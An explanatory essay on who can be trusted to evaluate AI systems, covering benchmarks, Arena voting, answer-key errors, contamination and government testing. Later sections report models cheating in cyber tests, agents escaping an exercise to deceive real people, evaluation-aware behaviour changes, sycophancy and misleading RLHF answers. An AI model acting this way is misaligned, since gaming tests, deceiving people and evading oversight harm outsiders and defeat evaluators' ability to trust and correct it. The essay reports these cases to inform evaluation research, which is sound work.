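# Who can be trusted to evaluate AI systems: central benchmarks, crowd-sourced judgement and many independent evaluators

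## What an AI evaluation is, and whom its reader has to trust

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces a claim about what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It can be a chemistry exam, an attempt to break into a simulated company network, or a crowd of people saying which of two answers they prefer. Most of the systems evaluated are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks on a computer.

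The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on every model. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues divide a benchmark into a test dataset (inputs paired with the desired outputs), a task that the dataset represents, and a metric, which turns a model's outputs into a number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, and its organiser decides which models appear on it.

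These numbers matter to both regulators and developers. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to, among other things, classify which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark. After reviewing about 110 critical studies, they warn that people trust benchmarks more than they should.

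Few people who read a score can repeat the test behind it, because the questions may be secret, the model may not be on sale yet, or the run may cost too much. They have to trust whoever did the work. That may be a central evaluator, which writes, runs and reports a test itself. It may be a crowd-sourced assessment, in which many members of the public supply the judgements, prompts or attacks. Or it may be a set of independent evaluators, several bodies that test the same system without sharing methods, data, funders or instructions. Most real evaluations mix these approaches, and tracing one score from start to finish shows where.

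### One score, five steps

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o1 scored 8.0 percent, or about 200 right answers, on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Models have improved a lot since then. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they arrived at the score.

Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for the exam, drawn by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. A question went forward to review only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts did. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the writers improve these questions. The organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set and kept some questions private, so a much smaller group than the question writers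 decided what was in the exam. The filter also affects the result, and Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. The 8 percent is a share of questions that had already stumped the models of the day, which is a much harsher measure than a share of the questions experts might ordinarily ask.

Next, somebody runs the model. The organisers gave every model the same standing instruction, to reason explicitly and then state a final answer.

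The third step is judging the outputs. The organisers used an LLM judge, a language model in place of a human grader. It compared each answer with the official one and accepted equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal. The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also one of the models being tested and came top of the published table with 13.4 percent on the text-only questions. This is probably less serious than it looks, because short answers and an answer key leave little room for favouritism, but it would be a real problem for essays.

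The evaluator must then choose how to combine the judgements into a score. The exam's main score is the share of correct answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that under this kind of scoring "I don't know" earns nothing, just like a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The organisers also published the calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy. If they had ranked the models by calibration error, DeepSeek-R1 would have come first and o3-mini second, from the same answers.

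Last, somebody decides what to publish. The organisers released the 2,500 questions and a table of scores, and *Nature* published a version of the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Because the questions are public, anyone can test a model on them, and OpenAI and Google have both featured the exam in reports on their own models. Scores in a developer's report and in the organisers' table appear under the same exam name, but different people may have run the model and chosen to publish the result.

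Arena, the platform known until 2026 as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, divides the same five steps differently. A user types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. The public therefore writes the tasks and judges the outputs, while the company controls the other three steps. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company decides which models qualify for the list and how often each one appears, and it shows new and leading models more often. It also waits for a model's rating to settle, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns wins and losses in pairs into one strength score per competitor. It has published its ranking code, but only a fraction of its data.

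A government institute can carry out all five steps itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI designs and runs its own tests and grades the answers with human experts or with LLM judges that it has calibrated against experts' scores. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when it built its recent networks, so the first step did involve some outside expertise. AISI also controls the last step, publication, and says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

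Other combinations are possible. Arena could give its complete votes to three universities and let each calculate a ranking, which would spread out the fourth step without changing the quality of the votes. The organisers of an exam with secret questions could let a crowd judge the answers. When someone complains about "centralised" or "crowd-sourced" evaluation, it helps to ask which step they mean.

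### Trust and trustworthiness

How much readers trust an evaluator can differ from how trustworthy it is. They may trust a famous leaderboard more than its methods justify, and a careful but little-known institute less than it deserves.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers on AI ethics, makes the same distinction between perceived and actual trustworthiness for AI systems. It warns that questionnaires and observations of how much people rely on something leave its actual trustworthiness uncertain. This also applies to evaluators, since the number of people who visit a leaderboard doesn't establish that it is trustworthy.

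A reader can reasonably trust an evaluator only if they believe, roughly, that it is competent, that it is honest, and that it was able to see enough of the system. Strength in one of these does not make up for a lack of another.

A competent evaluator must do more than calculate scores correctly. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a testing protocol, lists things an evaluator must show before its numbers mean anything, including that the event in question was observable and that the metric captures the intended mechanism. It also holds that a trustworthy evaluator should sometimes refuse to give a score. This standard is demanding, and it is hard for a leaderboard to meet because visitors expect to see every model ranked. Competence also depends on the claim being tested. A team that is excellent at testing hacking skills may not know how to test advice on medicines.

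Honesty covers what the evaluator leaves out as well as what it states. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers should test their own models but cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves, and that evaluators must be separate from the people who build the systems. AISI similarly argues that outside testing often has legitimacy because the tester has no conflict of interest. Who pays the tester complicates this. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* wants a third party to certify systems so that buyers and governments can rank them by trustworthiness, whereas AISI, writing in 2024, thought the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. AISI's caution seems right as far as it goes, because separating the tester from the developer removes a motive to mislead but does not improve a weak test.

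An evaluator can also limit its own discretion. Before it starts work on a model, AISI writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the kind of headline claims it expects to make. It does this largely to save time and catch mistakes, but this also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Readers outside the institute get that benefit only if they can compare the earlier document with the finished evaluation.

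Evaluators have the least control over the third condition, seeing enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system and lets the evaluator train it further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information that they often cannot check, and days to work when they would like weeks.

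AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, for instance, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is less time than AISI's *Early lessons* sets out for even its lightest tier of automated tests, which takes one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The next tier, which AISI considers necessary for meaningful conclusions about a worrying jump in ability, needs another one to two weeks of testing, and the deepest takes several weeks. This timetable is from 2024 and described an ideal, so AISI may well work faster now.

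Limited access weakens reassuring results the most. If an evaluator gets a model to do something dangerous, the model can do it, even if the evaluator had only four days and black-box access. If the evaluator finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or finding it may have required a fifth day or a version of the model without its safety training. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator without time to re-run a test can also overstate a danger. Developers have reasons to limit access, since deeper access can expose trade secrets and supporting outside testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that technical safeguards and practices borrowed from other industries can probably address both problems.

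Even the most centralised evaluator still depends on somebody else. AISI ran its December 2026 test on models with their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the public versions. An Arena voter sees only two answers, but that may be all the access anyone needs to support the claim that people prefer one answer to another.

### How researchers treat leaderboards they doubt

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, who know how these rankings come about. They were five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal referrals. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher then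 labelled 210 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method treats the analyst's interpretation as part of the work and does not check it against a second reader's.

The study's headline finding, that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough filter, goes further than its own counts support. Only three described using leaderboards to narrow down a choice. One participant called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space." Five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards before, and one said they had never checked a ranking. The three may have both distrusted leaderboards and used them, but for the other five, ignorance explains a lot of what the study calls scepticism.

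Seven of the eight participants named recommendations from peers as their main way of choosing a model, and one put the share at 90 percent. Seven also relied on trying models themselves. The participants ranked colleagues above outside evaluators, and outside evaluators above the companies selling the models. Only the three language researchers mentioned pressure to follow the rankings, saying that reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the best current models.

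All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes, like Arena, to those based on fixed tests. Seven knew that companies can train a model to do well on a fixed test. But five also raised the possibility that votes could be manipulated, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Some of this preference must have formed during the interviews, because the interviewers showed everyone a short visual guide to the two kinds of leaderboard, and most participants were new to the subject. Part of the appeal was that votes are easier to understand. One participant did not know what it meant for a model to score 68 or 72 percent on a well-known benchmark, whereas anyone can picture a person choosing the better of two answers.

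These proportions come from eight people in one university's circle, so they cannot be used as estimates for computer scientists in general, and Sadeghi and colleagues do not present them that way. The interviews are also evidence only about trust, and cannot show whether voting deserves the preference it got. Asking a colleague does not solve the problem, because the colleague usually could not repeat the test either and may have got the opinion from a leaderboard.

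Whether a reader should believe any of these sources depends on three questions. Do the judgements, from an expert's answer key or a stranger's vote, measure the quality that people take them to measure? Can somebody with money or a stake in the result buy or steer the evaluator? And if the remedy is to have many evaluators, each with its own methods and partial view, can they produce one answer that a reader can use?

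## What a test written and run by one body measures

A chemistry benchmark is useful only if a high score on it means that a model is good at chemistry. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality, or construct, that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent. If the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

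Reliability is separate from validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result each time it is run. An exam with a mistake in its answer key can be reliable, because it marks the same correct answer wrong every time. An evaluator can check reliability by repeating the test, but establishing validity requires an argument that connects the tasks to the quality being measured. A benchmark can become famous before anyone examines that argument closely. *Measuring what Matters* warns that weak links between tasks and qualities lead to poorly supported scientific claims and to policies without solid evidence, and it includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

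*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two established validity checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The check for convergent validity is whether two benchmarks for the same quality give similar results, and the check for discriminant validity is whether benchmarks for different qualities give different ones. If a benchmark for moral judgement ranked models in exactly the same order as a maths exam, for example, it would probably be measuring general ability rather than moral judgement.

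### The case for a central test

A central evaluator can do several things that a crowd can't. Experts write the tasks, so the answer key should be right. The evaluator can keep the tasks secret, so the answers shouldn't be in any model's training data. It tests every model under the same conditions, so differences in scores should come from the models. It can also negotiate controlled access to systems, sometimes to versions without the public safeguards, which should show their most dangerous capabilities.

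Even if all four premises held, the score might still mislead. A secret, error-free chemistry exam that treats every model identically measures how well models answer exam questions, but a reader may want to know whether a model is useful in a laboratory. In practice, there have been problems with each premise.

### Wrong answers in the key

Experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam, but its answer key contained many errors. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own agent and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29 percent of the official answers, give or take 3.7 points. The research supported about half, and the remaining 20 percent or so depended on interpretation.

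Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, revised the exam's paper in response and reported that its own checks found an error rate of 18 percent on a health-focused subset of the questions. The rate rose to 25 percent if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. So a good part of the disagreement between FutureHouse and the organisers may be about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong. At either rate, the answer key contains too many errors to be treated as the truth about chemistry.

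Part of the explanation is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The rule that leading models had to fail a question probably did more damage. A model that answers correctly will always "fail" a question with a wrong key, so the rule selected for errors as well as difficulty.

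Rough arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that only 3.5 percent of the 70,000 attempted questions, or 2,450, had a wrong answer in the key, and that the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those questions would then make up 19 percent of the 13,000 that passed. Nobody knows the real starting share, and later review must have removed some errors, but a small error rate among the question writers could easily become a large one in the exam.

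Errors in the answer key also limit how high a correct test-taker can score. If 18 percent of the chemistry answers in the key are wrong, a chemist who gets every question right scores about 82 percent, and a model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors. This hardly mattered when OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent on the whole exam, but it matters much more once models get close to the top.

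Software seems a safer subject, because running a program shows whether it works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model never sees. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

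OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, and another 5.1 percent had other faults.

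The 59.4 percent is a share of 138 problems that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent, and the leading models had already reached 80.9 percent.

It's possible to do better, but it takes a lot of work even when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote its questions in families, each with a "seed" question and several variants of the same task. Four people answered every seed question, and a reviewer of their 248 wrong answers blamed the question or its key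 for only four. The team then audited the 251 families that people had found easy, and threw out 115 for reasons that included ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong answers in the key, and variants that changed the task. People had answered only the seed questions, so faulty variants explain some of the difference between the reviewer's count and the audit's. Even so, nearly half of the families failed the audit after passing earlier rounds of checking.

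### Contamination and secret questions

Careful checking doesn't prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination can happen without any dishonesty. For example, the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose code, fixes and release notes are on the web, where developers collect training data.

One way to detect contamination is to look for success that skill can't explain. OpenAI first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model named that setting and the software version that introduced it.

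The company then tested what models had memorized. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task over 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the clearest cases for leaks.

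This is good evidence that contamination happened, but weaker evidence of how much it raised scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress goes somewhat further than its evidence. The argument is strongest for the flawed problems, where a model that has memorized the original fix can gain points by reproducing a function name, such as "get_annotation", that it would otherwise have to guess.

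Benchmark owners can put a password on the files or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep the files out of their training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. A more drastic defence is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the other 432.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent their answers from leaking onto the web. It doesn't fix errors in the answer key, and may make them harder to find. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers also has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Someone has to pay for the questions and hold them, which became an issue when OpenAI funded the maths benchmark FrontierMath. And a developer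 can train a model on thousands of similar tasks without seeing the real ones. This raises the model's score and perhaps also its skill, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the higher score reflects greater skill.

OpenAI's interim replacement was another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix from memory. Contamination may get worse, since the benchmark's public problems can also end up in training data.

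### One set of answers, several scores

An evaluator with a sound answer key and clean questions still has to turn the answers into a score. Kelly and colleagues show how much the result depends on this step. Their final benchmark has 136 families of four questions, and they ran 18 models six times on each question. The five top-ranked models scored 96 to 98 percent on the usual measure, the chance of a right answer on a single try.

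Kelly and colleagues prefer a stricter measure. They estimate the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. The average for the same five models drops to 85.8 percent, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4 percent. If an evaluator instead counted a family as solved when at least one of the 16 answers was right, all five models would score 100 percent.

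The strict measure uses the chance that four runs drawn from a model's six on a question are all correct. If *c* of the six are correct, that chance is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of *n*. The score for a family is the product of these chances over its four questions. The chance is 1 if all six runs are correct and 5/15, or one third, if five are. So a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores 96 percent on the usual measure and 33 percent on the strict one. The strict measure also spreads the models out. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

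Which score matters more depends on how the model is used. The single-try score is enough for someone who reads every answer before using it, while a company that lets a model process forms unattended should care much more about consistency. The 86 percent does not show that models are less dependable than people. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the final seed questions right, which is lower than the top models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times.

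The same data make it hard to say that the models were tested under identical conditions. Kelly and colleagues gave every model the questions with no extra instructions and no tools, but developers sell their models with adjustable "effort" settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The published ranking uses the highest setting tested for each model. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks first, loses at least 18 points on the strict measure, while Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks third, loses none and would finish well ahead of it. No setting is neutral, because companies may define a level such as "low" differently.

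Other choices mattered less. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is reasonable for harmless questions and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. If they had counted every refusal, cut-off answer and technical fault as correct, only three pairs of neighbours in the ranking would have swapped places. They also used a Google model to grade all the answers, including those from Google's own models. When they had an Anthropic model review the failures, it flagged only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible. That check could not catch wrong answers that the Google model had marked right.

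The benchmark also casts doubt on the assumption, carried over from human exams, that anyone who passes the hard paper could pass the easy one. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had much more trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. The two groups answered different sets of questions, all written to trip up models, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's score on an exam for doctors or lawyers like a person's, because the exam's designers could assume that human candidates were able to read a chart.

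### When a model recognises the test

Sound questions and sensible scoring don't help if a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, threatens some evaluations much more than others.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort a staged test of behaviour far more than a test of knowledge. Recognising a chemistry exam doesn't give the model the answers, although it could deliberately do badly, which is a real worry in tests of dangerous skills. In a staged test, the evaluator might set up a fictional company in which the model could quietly sabotage a project, to learn what it would do in a real company. A model that sees through the fiction may behave well for that reason alone, and then the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real company. AISI makes a related distinction between capability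 tests, which measure what a model can do, and alignment tests, which must establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute considers the latter a significantly harder scientific problem. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model that is both aware of tests and capable of deception could look harmless until its release.

The evidence so far on how awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which a model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations.

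Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. It seems that a model can recognise a test but fail it because it misunderstands what the tester wants.

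A few days later, a small experiment gave what looks like the opposite result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

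The two findings may be compatible. The added line told the model that this was a test and that the test concerned its behaviour, which is a strong hint about the purpose. Fable 5.2 may be better than older models at inferring the purpose from that hint. Either way, an evaluator can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always look better in tests than they are. Measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use requires records of real use, which outside evaluators seldom have.

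Evaluators have often checked a model's written reasoning for awareness that it is being tested, but this method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A model can also recognise a test without writing so. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access to a model's internals. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from that access, but it's hard to see how else an outsider could detect awareness that never appears in the text.

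### Errors at the AI Security Institute

AISI meets the premise of controlled access better than it meets the others, and its access includes models without their cyber safeguards. Two of its own reports from 2026 show other ways its tests can go wrong.

In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. Finding the flag is valid evidence of hacking skill only if the model does it by hacking within the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the software that runs the test. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model in that test kept looking for a workaround until its attempts to reach AISI's systems set off a security alert.

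AISI says that its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. This assurance is reasonable, but it covers only cheating that a reader can recognise. AISI also used a language model to look for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums. Questioning the models helped little, because their answers did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

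The more serious case came in July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, including through deception. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

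AISI's own decisions had contributed. It had deliberately left internet access open, had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. The institute wanted to measure how well a model can break into a network, but these runs measured what a model does when the rules seem to make success impossible. The mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some behaved the same way with correct instructions.

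The accident was a more realistic test of behaviour than most staged tests because the people involved were real. But AISI could not say when the agents understood this, or how far they thought they were still in a fictional exercise. Evaluation awareness therefore makes even this result hard to interpret.

Outside experts criticised the lack of proper monitoring during the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the experiment was good science and AISI was right to disclose the incident, but that proper monitoring should have been in place from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." The legal news service Out-Law noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models.

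The disclosure should count in favour of AISI's honesty and against some of its competence. AISI published embarrassing details that few outsiders could have found, including its failure to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also named changes that others could hold it to, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Nearly all of this comes from AISI's own account. When it published the incident report, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, review the incident, but the two had not yet settled what the review would cover.

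## What a crowd's votes measure

On Arena, the public writes the questions and judges the answers, two steps that caused much of the trouble in expert-written tests. A visitor puts a question to two models, can continue the conversation with both, and then votes for one of them, for a tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't easily vote for or against a particular company.

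Researchers from the SkyLab at the University of California, Berkeley, created the platform, and Arena published its first post about it on 3 May 2023. The ranking Arena released about three weeks later used 27,000 votes. By mid-2026 Arena was reporting more than 10 million users a month, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

The voters are unpaid. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, says they supply evaluations in exchange for free use of the models. It reports that the company Mercor, by contrast, charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers.

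### The case for asking the public

A developer can't train a model on a question that nobody has asked yet. Arena's prompts arrive live, so a model can't have memorised them the way models memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified. (Many people do type the same riddles and favourite test questions, so this protection isn't complete.)

Voters also judge answers to their own questions. Someone who wants a firm but friendly email to a landlord knows better than an examiner whether an answer will do. The journalist Benj Edwards argued similarly in 2024, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that benchmarks don't convey the subjective experience of using a language model and that side-by-side comparisons like Chatbot Arena's were a better way to judge new ones.

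Finally, no single author decides what counts as a good answer on Arena. If the writer of a benchmark thinks that good explanations are short, every model is judged by that preference. On Arena, people who like short explanations and people who like long ones can all vote.

A developer can train a model on what voters like without knowing what they will ask, which weakens the first of these arguments. Arena's own researchers trained image generators using 5 million of the platform's votes together with explicit scoring rules, and one of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that LMArena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

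LMArena has argued that it's good when testing and data help developers suit millions of people's preferences. Whether this is right depends on the task. An image generator is mostly meant to please people. But someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together needs a correct answer, and training a model to win votes may make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

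Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The study did not use Arena voters, but they usually have no more time than its participants did, and no answer key.

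### From "preferred" to "better"

A vote is direct evidence that one person preferred one answer to another. To conclude that the winning model is better, a reader has to assume that people can recognise the better answer and vote for it because it is better. There are good reasons to doubt this, since an answer's length and formatting can also influence votes.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on Chatbot Arena, measured these effects in *Does Style Matter?*. Their method, style control, adds four differences between the two answers to the statistical model behind the ranking: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, the ordinary calculation predicts the result of a vote from *a* − *b*. Style control predicts it from

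*a* − *b* + (length effect × difference in length) + (the same for headings, lists and bold text).

The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, it attributes that advantage to length, so a model that wins mainly by writing more gets a lower strength estimate.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. With style control on, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the adjusted ranking the default.

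The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, because correcting for length probably removes some real quality along with the padding. A longer answer may win because it looks impressive or because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the votes alone don't show which. The adjustment also assumes that length has the same effect everywhere, although people presumably want more words in an essay than in a translation of a menu. Arena sees nothing wrong with rewarding style, since formatting and prose are part of communicating well, and is more worried about stylish answers that hide errors.

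Flattery may also sway votes, and it is harder to measure than formatting such as headings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model so sycophantic that it endorsed users' bad ideas. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. Those trials weren't run on Arena, but Arena's voters give the same kind of judgement. A person told that their business plan is brilliant may prefer that answer and be worse off for it. LMArena has worked on "sentiment control" alongside style control, to separate the effect of tone on votes from that of helpfulness.

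### Checking the votes against experts and facts

The platform's founders made an early comparison of its voters with experts in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2024). They used random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Experts judged the answers without knowing which model had written them and checked facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with individual experts 73 to 83 percent of the time, not far below the 79 to 90 percent agreement between experts.

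This is good evidence that most votes aren't careless. But GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, and people agree more easily about a mismatch than about models of nearly equal skill, such as those competing for the top places on a leaderboard. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of votes, so the models would still be ranked in the right order even if a fifth of voters chose the worse answer at random. But if those voters all made the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, extra votes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

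*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some evidence of that mistake. People judged outputs that varied in assertiveness, and an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors they noticed. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Some of this work came from Cohere, which sells language models in competition with the companies at the top of Arena's rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known criticism of how Arena treats different developers, also has Cohere researchers as its corresponding authors. Cohere has a reason to look for faults in the ranking, but the faults it finds may still be real.

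Arena's own research supports the same conclusion in this case. In July 2026 Arena published a fact-check of about 130,000 battles between ordinary chat models and 40,000 between models with web search. Software split each answer into claims and kept the objective ones that a web search could settle. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the battle on facts.

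The agents checked more than 2 million claims. In the ordinary battles, an answer contained five claims on average, and 87 percent of claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Few voters will have caught them all, since some claims concern details such as the default setting of a function in a programming library.

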